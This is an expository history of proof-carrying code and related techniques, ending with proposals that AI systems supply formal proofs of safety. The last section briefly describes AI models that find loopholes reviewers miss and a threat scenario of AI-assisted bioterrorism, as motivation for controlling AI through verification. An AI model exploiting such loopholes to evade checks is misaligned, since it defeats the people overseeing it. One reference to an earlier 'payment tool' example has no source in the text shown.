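A later version could remove unneeded array-bounds checks. *Lectures on Proof-Carrying Code* (Lee, 2004) gives the example of a loop that copies one array into another. The compiler removes the check on the source array because the loop counts up to that array's length. It keeps the check on the destination array, which might be shorter, and the proof uses the outcome of that check to show that each write is safe.

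### Hints in place of proofs

Proofs of type safety are repetitive. In *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software*, Necula (2001) observed that they could be very large while being "quite shallow in mathematical content". At most points in a proof, only one step is possible, so the consumer's computer could work out that step itself and would need help only where it had a choice.

Necula and S. P. Rahul therefore replaced the proof checker with a simple prover. The consumer writes its safety rules as a logic program, in which each rule lists the smaller goals that together prove a larger one. The prover starts from the verification condition and works towards facts it already has. If only one rule fits the current goal, the prover applies it. If several fit, it reads the next few bits of the oracle, a string supplied with the code, and applies the rule they select. An ordinary prover would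 instead try the rules in turn and backtrack after each failure, which can take a very long time.

Suppose a proof must show that an address is safe to read, and four rules could establish this, one each for array elements, array lengths, object fields and method tables. Two bits are enough to select the rule for array elements. That rule leaves smaller goals, such as showing that a particular register holds an array. If only one known fact matches, that goal needs no bits. A written-out proof would name the rule, the array, the index and the element type, then repeat much of this when proving the smaller goals.

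The oracle is a certificate but not a proof. A hostile producer gains nothing by tampering with it, because the prover applies only the consumer's own rules. Bad hints can only make the prover fail, and then the consumer rejects the program.

Necula reported that oracles for compiled Java programs were 15 per cent of the size of the machine code and more than ten times smaller than the corresponding proofs, and that the method worked on programs of up to 100,000 lines. The published paper, *Oracle-based checking of untrusted software* (2001), gives an average of 12 per cent and a thirtyfold reduction. Both percentages are a little above the 5 to 10 per cent that Colby and colleagues had hoped for based on early results, but an oracle of that size is still a minor part of the download. The saving depends on the property being simple, because a proof that needs an unusual idea at every step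 has more choices to resolve and so needs a larger oracle.

### A small checker with a large companion

The type checker that validates proofs stayed small, but the verification-condition generator grew. According to Lee, Special J's generator had about 20,000 lines of C. About 12,300 lines followed the flow of control and tracked registers and the stack, 3,300 decoded x86 instructions, and 3,800 handled Java's class files and exceptions. An error in any of these lines could lead the consumer to check a proof of the wrong formula.

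The consumer also had to trust the rules. Special J's proofs were about x86 code, but its rules included Java's type system and the exact layout that one compiler used for arrays. Lee pointed out that such specific rules keep proofs compact. He also listed some "quick hacks", such as separate axioms that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are not less than 0, and then asked, on a later slide, how anyone knows that the rules are right.

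A small mistake can break these rules. The array rule in Lee's lectures requires the index to be below the length when both are read as unsigned numbers, so −1 is read as a very large number and fails. If the rule used the ordinary signed comparison without a lower bound, an index of −1 would pass, and a program could read memory in front of the array with a valid proof that it was safe. *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, by Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues, cites a bug found in Special J as evidence that making a safety logic sound is not trivial.

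Another drawback of fixed rules is that a consumer whose rules describe how one Java compiler lays out data in memory cannot accept programs written in other languages.

### Deriving the rules from the processor

Appel and Felty (2000), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed removing both the generator and the typing rules from the trusted computing base. The consumer supplies only standard logic and arithmetic, a description of the processor, and the safety policy, and the producer must prove everything else. Appel named the approach foundational proof-carrying code.

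The definition of safety again relies on an imaginary processor that gets stuck. Each instruction is a logical relation between the machine's states before and after it, and a forbidden load has no next state. A program is safe if, wherever the consumer places it in memory, every state it can reach has a next state. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) gives this definition in a few lines of logic. In earlier systems, people had proved on paper that a true verification condition implies safety, and the consumer had to trust that argument and the program that implemented it. Here the producer's proof includes every step needed to show that the program, stored as numbers in memory, meets the definition of safety.

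Appel and Felty's smallest example is a program of two instructions, encoded as the numbers 2210 and 4070 and stored at addresses 100 and 101. On their imaginary machine, 2210 loads register 2 from the address in register 1, and 4070 jumps to the address in register 7. The consumer guarantees that register 1 holds a readable address and register 7 a valid return address. The proof uses an invariant with one case for each position in the program's execution. At 100, both guarantees hold; at 101, register 7 still holds a valid return address; after that, the program has returned safely. The invariant must also state that both instructions are still in place, because the machine's definition allows a program to overwrite itself. The producer proves that the invariant holds at the start and that every step preserves it.

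Larger programs need types, and this is where the approach differs most clearly from Special J. Appel and Felty define a type as a property of an address in a given memory. An address v holds a pair with component types A and B if v and v + 1 are readable, the word at v has type A, and the word at v + 1 has type B. It follows from this definition that the first word of a pair is readable, and the producer proves this once as a lemma, whereas in Necula's system it was a rule the consumer had to trust. A producer using a different language can supply different definitions, and if its type system is unsound, the proof of some lemma will fail.

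Creating data was harder to handle because a program must store two words to build a new pair, which changes the memory. If register 1 held a pair before the stores, it might not afterward, because they could have overwritten that pair. Appel and Felty added the set of allocated addresses to their definition of a type. They then required every value to keep its type when the set grows and when the program stores something outside it. This is enough for programs that never change data after creating it, but most programs do. Appel acknowledged in 2001 that the model could not yet represent record fields that a program updates.

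### How much smaller?

*JVM TCB* (Appel and Wang, 2002) counted the lines of source code in several Java systems where a bug could break type safety. The last row of the table is a design target.

| System | Compiler and verifier, or proof checker and rules | Garbage collector and core runtime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun's JDK 1.3, simple compiler | 38,200 | 16,000 | 54,200 |
| Sun's Hotspot, optimising compiler | 204,500 | 24,600 | 229,100 |
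| Special J | 25,000 | 9,600 (partly estimated) | 34,600 |
| Foundational system, as planned | 2,650 | 950 | 3,600 |

The Princeton group soon built the checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) reports a trusted base of under 2,700 lines for Sun's Sparc processor. The specification takes up 1,865 lines, including 1,465 that describe the processor's instructions and 105 that define safety. The C program that checks proofs makes up the rest. The paper compares this total with 36,000 lines for Special J, but that figure includes Special J's runtime and garbage collector, while the Princeton total includes neither component. The fair comparison is with the 25,000 lines in the table, which gives a ninefold reduction.

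Lines of code are a crude measure, but some evidence suggests they matter. Appel and colleagues cite a finding that the first browsers to run Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 25,000 lines would contain about eight such bugs and 2,700 lines about one. A person can also examine all 2,700 lines, which is not realistic for Hotspot.

The measurements cover only type safety. A type-safe program can still delete files if the library allows it, so Appel and Wang also counted the trusted libraries that control access to files and networks. Including them raised the total for Sun's JDK from 54,200 lines to 87,200. They thought 65,000 lines was plausible for a complete foundational system, about eighteen times their target for type safety alone. Proof-carrying code at the time did not reduce the size of these libraries.

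Wildmoser and colleagues in Munich instead kept the generator and proved it correct. Appel had called a machine-checkable correctness proof of a full generator "a daunting task". The group made it manageable by writing a small generator that is independent of any particular programming language, policy or logic. They proved in Isabelle, a proof assistant, that a well-formed program is safe if its verification condition has a proof. Anyone using the generator for a real language must first show that their description of the language meets explicit assumptions, such as that it includes every possible jump. The group did this for a simple assembly language and a policy that forbids arithmetic overflow, but they did not verify a generator as large as Special J's.

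A smaller trusted base usually means larger proofs or slower checking. Appel and colleagues rejected oracles because they would have made the checker more complex than the team was willing to trust. They accepted larger proofs and stored repeated parts only once. Lee and Andrew Bernard built a system that also had no trusted generator, and found that it checked proofs much more slowly. Wu, Appel and Stump, in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, later combined short certificates with rules whose soundness a machine had checked. Necula and Schneck (2003), in *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators*, let the producer supply most of the verifier as well as the code, so the consumer had to trust only a small core.

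### Typed assembly language and Java

Typed assembly language, a close relative of proof-carrying code, appeared in the late 1990s. Its compiler labels each block of assembly code with the types that the registers must hold on entry. These labels serve as the proof, and the consumer runs a type checker to verify them. The consumer must trust the typing rules, the type checker and the assembler that produces the machine code. Necula and Lee pointed out in 1998 that such type systems still had trouble with code from which the compiler had removed bounds checks, because safety then depends on arithmetic as well as types. *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers*, by Condit, Chen and colleagues (2008), showed that a large optimising compiler could preserve types down to its output and still optimise extensively.

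Java brought a simple form of the idea to ordinary computers. A Java program normally arrives as bytecode, instructions for a virtual machine, and the consumer's verifier checks its types before the program runs. The original verifier had to infer these types. If one path left a string in a variable and another left a number, the verifier had to find a type that covered both where the paths met, and in a loop it had to repeat the analysis until nothing changed. Since Java 6, released in 2006, the compiler has been able to record the types at these meeting points in a table inside the class file. The verifier then reads the code once and confirms that every path agrees with the table. Java 7 made the table compulsory for newly compiled classes.

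The table corresponds to Touchstone's loop invariants, and the checker likewise rejects a program if an entry is false. In *Verified Bytecode Verification and Type-Certifying Compilation*, Klein and Strecker built a compiler for a subset of Java that emits type certificates of this kind, and proved in Isabelle that the bytecode it produces always passes verification.

However, the check covers only the bytecode. The virtual machine then translates the bytecode into machine code, so the translator remains in the trusted base. In Hotspot, the translator accounted for most of the 204,500 lines in the table above. Researchers at the Kestrel Institute also report, on its *Java Project* page, that the verifiers in three successive versions of Sun's Java had subtle bugs that allowed programs to violate type safety.

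### The Linux kernel's verifier

The packet filters in Necula and Lee's first experiment also have a modern successor, eBPF. Since 2014 the Linux kernel has accepted small programs in this language, which extends the one used by the BSD Packet Filter. Administrators use them to filter traffic, measure performance and enforce security rules. The kernel compiles the programs to machine code and runs them at close to full speed, as Necula and Lee wanted, but they carry no proofs.

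Instead, a verifier inside the kernel tries to construct the safety argument on its own. It follows the possible paths through the program and records facts about each register, such as whether the register holds an address and the smallest and largest numbers it could contain. At each memory access, the verifier checks that every value in the recorded range would be safe.

Under this arrangement, programmers supply only the code, but a complicated analysis runs in the most sensitive part of the system. In 2020 and 2021, security researchers found errors in the verifier's range calculations that allowed a local user to take control of the kernel. The verifier also rejects some safe programs because ranges are only approximate, and programmers then have to rewrite correct code until it passes. Suppose x lies between 0 and 15, and a program sets y to 15 − x. The sum x + y is always 15, a valid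 index into an array of 16 elements. But a verifier that keeps only a separate range for each variable finds that y also lies between 0 and 15, calculates that the sum could be as large as 30, and rejects the program.

In 2025, Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich proposed a remedy that divides the work as Necula and Lee did. When the verifier is about to reject a program because a range is too wide, it works out what condition would justify a narrower range and sends it to a program outside the kernel. In the example, the condition is that x + (15 − x) is at most 15. An automatic solver searches for a proof, the kernel checks it, and the verifier continues with the narrower range. Because the kernel chooses the condition, a hostile program cannot substitute an easier one. The method makes the verifier more precise but does not shrink the kernel's trusted code, because it adds a proof checker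 to the existing verifier.

### Why complete proof-carrying code stayed rare

The overhead of proofs cannot fully explain why proof-carrying code did not spread. By 2001, a compiler could automatically generate certificates of type safety for large Java programs. The certificates added about an eighth to the size of the code, and Lee put the checker at under 52 kilobytes. If overhead had been the only obstacle, the technique should have spread at least among Java users.

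But those users already had type safety from the bytecode verifier. Special J offered more speed and a smaller trusted base, but just-in-time compilers were reducing the speed advantage, and a smaller trusted base is unlikely to persuade someone who must also trust an operating system. Lee conceded this in his lectures, remarking that Windows had more bugs than any certified-code system. Most other consumers also had adequate substitutes in signatures and run-time checks. Lee rightly objected that a signature rests on personal authority and that monitoring a program as it runs slows it down. But a company that buys software from a known supplier may be content with a signature, and inserted run-time checks had slowed Necula and Lee's packet filters only modestly. Web browsers later adopted a similar compromise in WebAssembly, a compiled-code format that combines a quick type check with run-time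 limits on memory access.

Richer policies would have offered something that the substitutes could not, but proving that programs met them took too much work. Mobius, a European research project on proof-carrying code, called generating certificates a fundamental issue for any practical deployment, and noted that certifying compilers had been deliberately limited to simple type safety. A compiler can justify that an index is in range because it already needs that fact to compile the program. It has no information about whether a payment goes to the right supplier, so a person would have to write the invariants and often much of the proof. In one experiment with richer policies, described in *Proof-carrying Bytecode*, Gilmore and Prowse packaged Java programs with Isabelle proofs that they would stay within stated resource limits, and a consumer could refuse any program that exceeded its own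 limits.

Someone also has to write the safety policy. Lee said the right policy is "Whatever the host's administrator wants it to be!", but admitted that this is not always easy to settle in practice. Special J's machine code ran alongside the Java virtual machine and shared its stack, which Java checks to determine which code is requesting access to a protected resource. Lee asked whether a program that forged entries on that stack would count as safe. Java's typing rules do not settle this, so the administrator would have to notice the problem and write a rule against it before anyone could demand a proof.

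## 1999 to 2020: proofs attached to access requests and plans

In proof-carrying code, the proof covers everything a program could do in any run. In 1999, researchers began attaching proofs to single requests, such as "read this file" or "open this door". The effect of such a request is usually obvious, but the consumer needs to know whether the person making it has permission. That depends on what other people have stated, such as who is in charge of a room, who may use it, and which cryptographic key belongs to whom. The premises of these proofs are therefore mostly signed statements, whereas Necula and Lee's were facts about a processor and its memory.

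### "A says F"

By the late 1990s, several systems let computers in different organisations exchange credentials, which are digitally signed statements about names, keys and permissions. Each system had its own fixed rules for combining them. The Taos operating system was designed around an expressive logic, but its servers had to work out for themselves whether to grant a request, so it implemented only a fragment of the logic for which an algorithm can always find the answer. *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) avoided this restriction by having the client construct the proof. The server publishes its assumptions and a goal, and only checks the proof that the client sends. Later papers call the method proof-carrying authorisation, because it establishes what someone may do.

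The basic statement has the form "A says F". Here F is any statement and A is a principal, which can be a person, a machine or a cryptographic key. Two rules apply to every principal:

- if F is true, then A says F;
- if A says F, and A says (F ⇒ G), then A says G.

A third rule connects the logic to cryptography. If a valid signature made with key K is attached to F, then K says F.

The logic has no rule for inferring F from "A says F", since anyone can sign "I may open the laboratory". A server has to assume that a particular principal has authority over a particular matter. Appel and Felten write this assumption as "A controls F", short for (A says F) ⇒ F. They also define "A speaksfor B" to mean that B says everything A says. For example, a person's key speaks for that person.

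### A student opens a laboratory door

Suppose a professor runs a laboratory and wants to let a student in. The university's registry records which key belongs to whom. The door's computer is the consumer, and the goal is open(lab). The student's phone is the producer. The keys of the registry, the professor and the student are Kr, Kp and Ks. The phone sends the proof, which includes three signed statements on lines 5 to 7.

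| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prof controls open(lab) | the door's assumption |
| 2 | Kp speaksfor Prof | the door's assumption |
| 3 | Kr speaksfor Registry | the door's assumption |
| 4 | Registry controls (Ks speaksfor Student) | the door's assumption that the registry controls all such statements about keys |
| 5 | Kr says (Ks speaksfor Student) | the registry's signature |
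| 6 | Kp says (Student controls open(lab)) | the professor's signature |
| 7 | Ks says open(lab) | the student's signature |
| 8 | Registry says (Ks speaksfor Student) | lines 3 and 5 |
| 9 | Ks speaksfor Student | lines 4 and 8 |
| 10 | Student says open(lab) | lines 7 and 9 |
| 11 | Prof says (Student controls open(lab)) | lines 2 and 6 |
| 12 | Prof says (Student says open(lab)) | line 10, since every principal says whatever is true |
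| 13 | Prof says open(lab) | lines 11 and 12 |
| 14 | open(lab) | lines 1 and 13 |

The delegation takes effect at line 13. In full, line 11 is "Prof says ((Student says open(lab)) ⇒ open(lab))". Line 12 supplies the left-hand side of that implication, so the second rule for principals gives the right-hand side. The professor never signed a request to open the door this time, but the request follows from what the professor did sign.

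Without the professor's signature, the student could sign "Student controls open(lab)" instead. This would yield only "Student says (Student controls open(lab))", and none of the door's assumptions gives the student authority to decide who controls access to the lab. If the professor signed a false statement such as 0 = 1, then "Prof says F" would follow for every F. Anyone with a copy of that signature could then open the laboratory, but not any room that the professor doesn't control.

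### An undecidable logic with a simple checker

The definition of "speaksfor" refers to every statement a principal might make. A logic that can quantify over statements and predicates in this way is called higher-order. No algorithm can determine, for every statement in such a logic, whether a proof exists, so a server that had to search for a proof itself might never finish.

Appel and Felten accepted this because a higher-order logic lets applications add new kinds of delegation without requiring servers to trust new rules. In earlier systems, each new kind needed an added rule, and every server had to trust that the rule was sound. In a higher-order logic, the application can define the new concept and prove the rule as a lemma. The client sends the definition and proof with the request, so a server can check them even if it has never encountered the concept. Appel and Felten used this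 method to express the central data structure of SPKI, an existing credential system, and prove one of its rules for chaining credentials. They believed that other systems could be expressed in the same way, which would allow one proof to combine credentials from several of them.

The server's work stays simple because it doesn't have to search for a proof. For the laboratory door, the computer verifies three signatures and confirms that each later line follows from the lines it cites. Appel and Felten wrote their inference rules in 46 lines, plus about a dozen for arithmetic, and the proof-checking algorithm they used had 1,540 lines. In a similar example without the delegation, the statement took up 84 words and its proof 123. The client's search is easier than the theory suggests, because someone who asks for access usually knows why they should have it.

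Appel and Felten acknowledge that a simple, decidable logic makes it easier to prove that Alice can never read a certain file. With their more expressive logic, a server can easily check any one request, but the administrator who writes its policy may struggle to predict which requests could ever succeed.

Clients also need to see the server's assumptions to build a proof, but an organisation may not want to publish who controls what. Appel and Felten suggested telling each client only the assumptions relevant to them. In *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, Bauer, Schneider and Felten described a system they had built that could use pieces of a policy stored on different computers while hiding some of them from unauthorised clients.

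### Finding proofs with phones

The most thorough test of the idea took place at Carnegie Mellon University. *Device-enabled authorization in the grey system* (Bauer, Garriss and colleagues, 2005) describes Grey, software that let people open doors and delegate access with a smartphone. The team was then equipping more than 65 doors on two floors. The lecture notes for CMU's *Distributed Authorization* use these doors as their main example, in which faculty members "own" their offices.

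In such a system, no single device has all the credentials. The student's phone may hold one, the professor's phone another, and a third may not exist until someone agrees to sign it. *Distributed proving in access-control systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2005) divided the search for a proof among the devices. A phone that needed to prove "Bob says F" would send a request to Bob's phone. The paper showed that this method finds a proof whenever a central prover that fetches credentials from other devices would. In the paper's measurements, the method also made fewer remote requests and interrupted users less often.

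The system had run for over a year by the time of a later paper, *Efficient Proving for Practical Distributed Access-Control Systems*, by Bauer, Garriss and Reiter. It controlled about 35 doors and computer logins, and more than 35 people used it daily. The paper gives an example from the policies in use. Alice manages a machine room with three doors. She has created a group that may open all three and made Bob a member. Charlie, who has no access, asks her for help. Alice's phone must identify a new credential that would let him in. For instance, she could add him to the group or delegate one door to him.

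This is harder than finding a proof from existing credentials, because the phone has to consider statements that nobody has signed yet. The phone should also leave some choices to people, because Charlie may know that Bob is more likely to help, or that Alice does not want requests at three in the morning. When the team extended their earlier method in the obvious way, Alice's phone, a Nokia N70, needed more than five minutes to list her options. Their new method found the most common options in two seconds and produced a provably complete list in well under a minute.

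Most of the gain came from changing when the phone did its work. It combined credentials into chains of delegation before anyone requested access. During a request, it put off any step that required a person's consent or a message to another device until it had established that the step would help complete the proof. In the team's tests, the set of stored chains grew roughly in proportion to the number of credentials, although in theory it could grow exponentially. These results cover policies built mainly from delegation, in a logic with only a few rules, so they do not show that a phone could find proofs as quickly in Appel and Felten's full logic.

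Despite Grey's good performance, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues observed failures, misunderstandings and uses that the designers had not intended in a trial of the system (*Lessons learned from the deployment of a smartphone-based access-control system*, 2007).

### Proofs as log entries

An ordinary security log records that a computer allowed a request, but not why. In *Evidence-based Audit*, Vaughan, Jia and colleagues (2008) argued that the log should also contain the proof that justified allowing the request. In their design, a small trusted program called the kernel controls applications' access to a protected resource such as a file system. To open a file, an application must give the kernel a proof of "K says OkToOpen(file, mode)", where K is the kernel and the mode is, for example, read-only. The kernel writes the proof to the log and opens the file. It then signs a statement that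 it opened the file, logs the statement, and returns it to the application as a receipt.

The application can construct its proof by any method, so the complicated reasoning about policy happens outside the trusted computing base. An auditor can recheck any logged proof without relying on the kernel's original decision.

An auditor can also use a proof to work out who is accountable for a call. In an example from Vaughan and colleagues, the policy lets anyone make a certain kind of remote call if they sign its input. Suppose the proof for a call with the input "ab" contains Bob's signature on "ab" and Carol's signature on "cd". The auditor can simplify the proof by removing steps that contribute nothing to its conclusion. This removes Carol's signature and leaves Bob's, so Bob is accountable for the call. Carol's signature still needs an explanation, because the application may be malfunctioning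 or Carol may have signed something she should not have. Vaughan and colleagues proved that simplification always ends and always gives the same result, so two auditors who simplify the same proof will agree on which signatures mattered.

The log also helps to find bad rules. Suppose an administrator mistakenly writes a rule that anyone who may read and append to a file may also open it for reading and writing. A user who was only supposed to append could then erase the file's contents. The kernel would accept the proof because the rule permits the access. But the proof must cite the rule, so the log records every use of it. This doesn't prevent the first misuse, but it limits how long the mistake can go unnoticed.

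A valid proof shows an auditor that the institution's written rules allowed the access, but not that the institution intended to allow it. Similarly, a signature proves that someone used Bob's key, and Vaughan and colleagues assumed that this person was Bob. Their kernel logs only requests that come with an acceptable proof. They suggested also logging failed attempts, which could reveal rules that are too strict.

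The group built these ideas into a programming language called Aura. Jia, Vaughan and colleagues (2008) introduce it in *AURA* with the example of a jukebox. The function playFor takes a song s, a person p, and a proof of "self says MayPlay(p, s)", where "self" is the identity under which the program runs. A programmer who forgets the proof gets a type error before the program runs. The function playFor wraps a second function that plays the song without any checks. Programmers cannot call this second function directly, which is how Aura achieves complete mediation. The language also logs the arguments of playFor automatically, so programmers cannot write code that plays a song without leaving a record. Jia and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to prove that Aura's type system is sound and that its type checker always reaches an answer.

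### When a premise expires

A consumer of proof-carrying code can check a program once and run it for years, because neither the code nor the laws of arithmetic change. The student's proof, however, depends on facts that can change overnight. If the student graduates, the professor moves to another laboratory, or a thief steals a phone, every step of the proof is still valid, but one of its premises no longer holds.

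Appel and Felten handled this by including time in the statements. Instead of "Student controls open(lab)", the professor signs "now(door) < 500 ⇒ Student controls open(lab)", where now(door) is the time on the door's clock. When the computer checks a proof, it adds the current time to its assumptions. If now(door) = 480, then now(door) < 500 is true. Every principal says whatever is true, so the professor also says now(door) < 500, and the original delegation follows. From time 500, now(door) < 500 can no longer be derived, so the proof fails.

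Clocks on different machines may show different times, so a deadline has to specify which machine's clock it uses. Suppose the registry's credential is valid until 600 on the registry's clock, and the door's clock reads 590. If the proof includes a trusted statement that the two clocks differ by less than 5, the registry's clock must read less than 595, so the credential is still valid.

To be able to withdraw permission before the deadline, the professor can sign "F, unless I have revoked it" and regularly issue a signed list of everything revoked, with each list valid for a short time. The student's phone must attach a current list to prove that F is not on it. If each list is valid for one minute, a student who loses access can use the door for at most another minute, but the professor's computer has to sign 1,440 lists a day. If a list fails to arrive, the student is locked out even if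 F has not been revoked.

Later systems handled expiry outside the logic. The phones in the Carnegie Mellon deployment stored each conclusion with the credentials behind it, and deleted the conclusion when any of those credentials expired or was revoked by its author. Vaughan and colleagues considered having the kernel check the dates on all signatures just before it logs a proof. This is easy to build, but the kernel may then reject a correct proof, and the program's author cannot reason about when that will happen. They also pointed to a logic that Garg, DeYoung and Pfenning were developing, in which each statement includes the time interval during which it holds. They left revocation in Aura to future work.

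Some permissions should expire once used. If a company authorises one payment of 30 euros, an agent should not be able to submit the same proof twice. In *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, Bowers, Bauer and colleagues designed credentials that allow a limited number of uses, such as opening a door once. Logic alone cannot enforce this limit, because an ordinary proof can use a premise any number of times and digital files are easy to copy. The system therefore has to track which credentials have been used and ensure that a crash partway through does not use one up without granting access.

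All these methods establish that the premises hold when the consumer checks the proof. A door opens a moment after the check, but an agent's action could run late enough that the premises no longer hold.

### Plans as typed programs

A proof of authorisation shows that the right people agreed to an action, but not what the action will do. Automated planning, a branch of AI that dates from the 1970s, deals with the effects of actions. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current state, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. PDDL, the standard language for such problems, describes each action by its preconditions and effects.

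Planners are complex programs and make mistakes. A separate program called a validator can check a finished plan, but Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) reported that VAL, a widely used validator, had bugs that led it to accept some incorrect plans. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking plans in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. A second paper with the same main title (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) revised the logic and automated the production of proofs.

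Their running example is a robot hand that must stack block a on block b. It has two actions:

- *Pick up x* requires that the hand is empty, x is on the table and x is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Afterwards the hand holds x, so it is not empty, and x is not on the table.
- *Put x on y* requires that x and y are different blocks, the hand holds x and y is clear. Afterwards x is on y, y is not clear, and the hand is empty and no longer holds x.

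The plan is to pick up *a* and then put it on *b*. The table tracks each fact through the two steps. A dash means that the description doesn't specify whether the fact is true.

| Fact | At the start | After "pick up a" | After "put a on b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is on the table | true | false | false |
| b is on the table | true | true | true |
| a is clear | true | true | true |
| b is clear | true | true | false |
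| the hand is empty | true | false | true |
| the hand holds a | – | true | false |
| a is on b | – | – | true |

All three preconditions of the first action are true at the start. The second action requires that the hand is holding a and that b is clear, and both are true after the first action. The goal is that a is on b and b is on the table, and the last column contains both facts.

To turn this into a proof, Hill and colleagues treat a plan as a function and the states before and after it as the function's type. The two-step plan has the type "start state to goal state", and Agda's type checker accepts the plan only with a derivation of that type from a few rules. One rule joins two plans if the state after the first provides everything the second requires. Another, the frame rule, keeps facts that an action doesn't affect, such as b being on the table while the hand picks up a. A third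 discards facts that the goal doesn't mention. If the plan's two steps were in the wrong order, the derivation would fail immediately, because nothing in the start state implies that the hand holds a.

Hill and colleagues proved, and checked in Agda, that if a plan has a given type, carrying it out in any world that matches the start state leads to a world that matches the goal. The theorem assumes the software that performs each action changes the world exactly as the action's description specifies. For example, if a robot hand sometimes drops a block, the proof remains valid but the plan may not produce the intended tower.

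Descriptions can also contradict themselves. The 2019 version assumed, without checking, that no state contains both a fact and its opposite. Schwaab and colleagues broke this assumption by defining a "naughty" action after which the hand is both empty and not empty. The type checker accepted a plan that used this action, and the plan and the assumption together allowed a proof of "false".

The same fault can go unnoticed in realistic problems. In a delivery problem, moving a car means that it is no longer at the first place and is now at the second. If both places are the museum, the car is both at the museum and not there. PDDL does not specify which effect comes first, so some planners conclude that the car is at the museum and others that it isn't. The 2020 rules allow only consistent states, so Agda rejects the plan.

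Hill and colleagues tested their tool on four standard planning problems, using a desktop processor with 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Problem | Time to check the proof (s) | Time to generate it (s) | Actions in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 15.66 | 0.03 | 9 |
| Blocksworld | 10.33 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Mprime | 42.02 | 0.09 | 11 |
| Logistics | 28.86 | 0.07 | 24 |

Checking took hundreds of times as long as generating the proof, the reverse of what Necula and Lee found for packet filters. One reason is that the generation times leave out the hard search, which the planner had already done. Another is that the tool wrote very wasteful proofs. It applied the frame rule separately to every unaffected fact at every step, and these applications made up 838 of the 887 rule applications in the Logistics proof. Hill and colleagues expected a better generator to remove most of them, so the times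 are a poor guide to how fast such checking could be.

The types can express limits as well as goals. With a few more lines of code, Hill and colleagues gave the robot a fixed amount of energy and made each action use one unit, so no plan could use more energy than the robot had. *Actions You Can Handle* (Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to more general properties of plans. The 2020 system could not handle actions that overlap or depend on timing, and it could not represent a person or another machine changing the blocks while the robot worked.

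## 2023 to 2025: proposals to require proofs from AI systems, and the first agent prototypes

### Why the idea returned

Proving properties more complex than type safety had taken a lot of human work, but machine learning began to reduce that work. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites an OpenAI model that proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, in 2020, and a Meta system that proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. Proofs remained easy to check, since one Metamath checker is 300 lines of Python and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

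Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to further speed up the search for proofs by splitting them into parts. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. If there are 2ⁿ candidates of length n, a blind search for a proof of length 40 may have to check 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. If a model can guess a statement halfway through the proof, searching for the two halves separately covers about two million candidates in total.

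AI also gave consumers a new reason to want proofs. A capable model can write the proofs, but nobody can predict all its behaviour, and it may be better at finding loopholes than the people who review its work. Proofs let the consumer use the model's work without trusting the model. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* extends this idea to a market in which AI agents sell new skills to each other as code modules, even to competitors with good reason to distrust them.

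### Provably safe systems

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, wanted to apply proof-carrying code to every technology that a hostile AI could use to cause a catastrophe. Computer chips would run only programs that come with proofs. Drones, laboratory machines and chip factories would contain what Tegmark and Omohundro call provable contracts, which are gates built into secure hardware that check a formal specification before the device acts. Further contracts would control changes to the rules, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

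They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA, and releases it from drones. Under their proposal, the design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the group would have to get past all four checks.

Producing the software takes four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to control the specification, with AI helping to make it complete, and wanted AI to take over the other three steps. They expected the finished software to be ordinary code rather than a neural network, because the inner workings of language models seemed too messy to verify. A network would learn the task, and other AI tools would then extract what it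 had learned as code. This extraction is the most speculative part of the plan, and the agent prototypes of 2025 avoided it by leaving the network as it was and checking its output.

The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI with general abilities at or above the human level. The argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem), which states that anything true in every situation that fits the axioms can be proved from them. So if a safety property has no proof, some situation that fits the axioms violates it, and a powerful adversary may find that situation.

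For a computer with finite memory and a complete description, this reasoning is correct. But the only proof may amount to a list of every state the machine can reach, and a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. A failed search for a proof therefore doesn't show that the system has a flaw. And if the description leaves something out, as the model of the payment tool left out the fee, an unsafe system can have a valid proof.

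### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalized the proposal into a framework with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

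The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes reliable with more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component. The table gives a weak and a strong option for each component.

| Component | Weak option | Strong option |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that works as a black box | a model formally verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
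| Safety specification | rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a comprehensive property that people have written out formally |
| Verifier | ad hoc tests | a sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |

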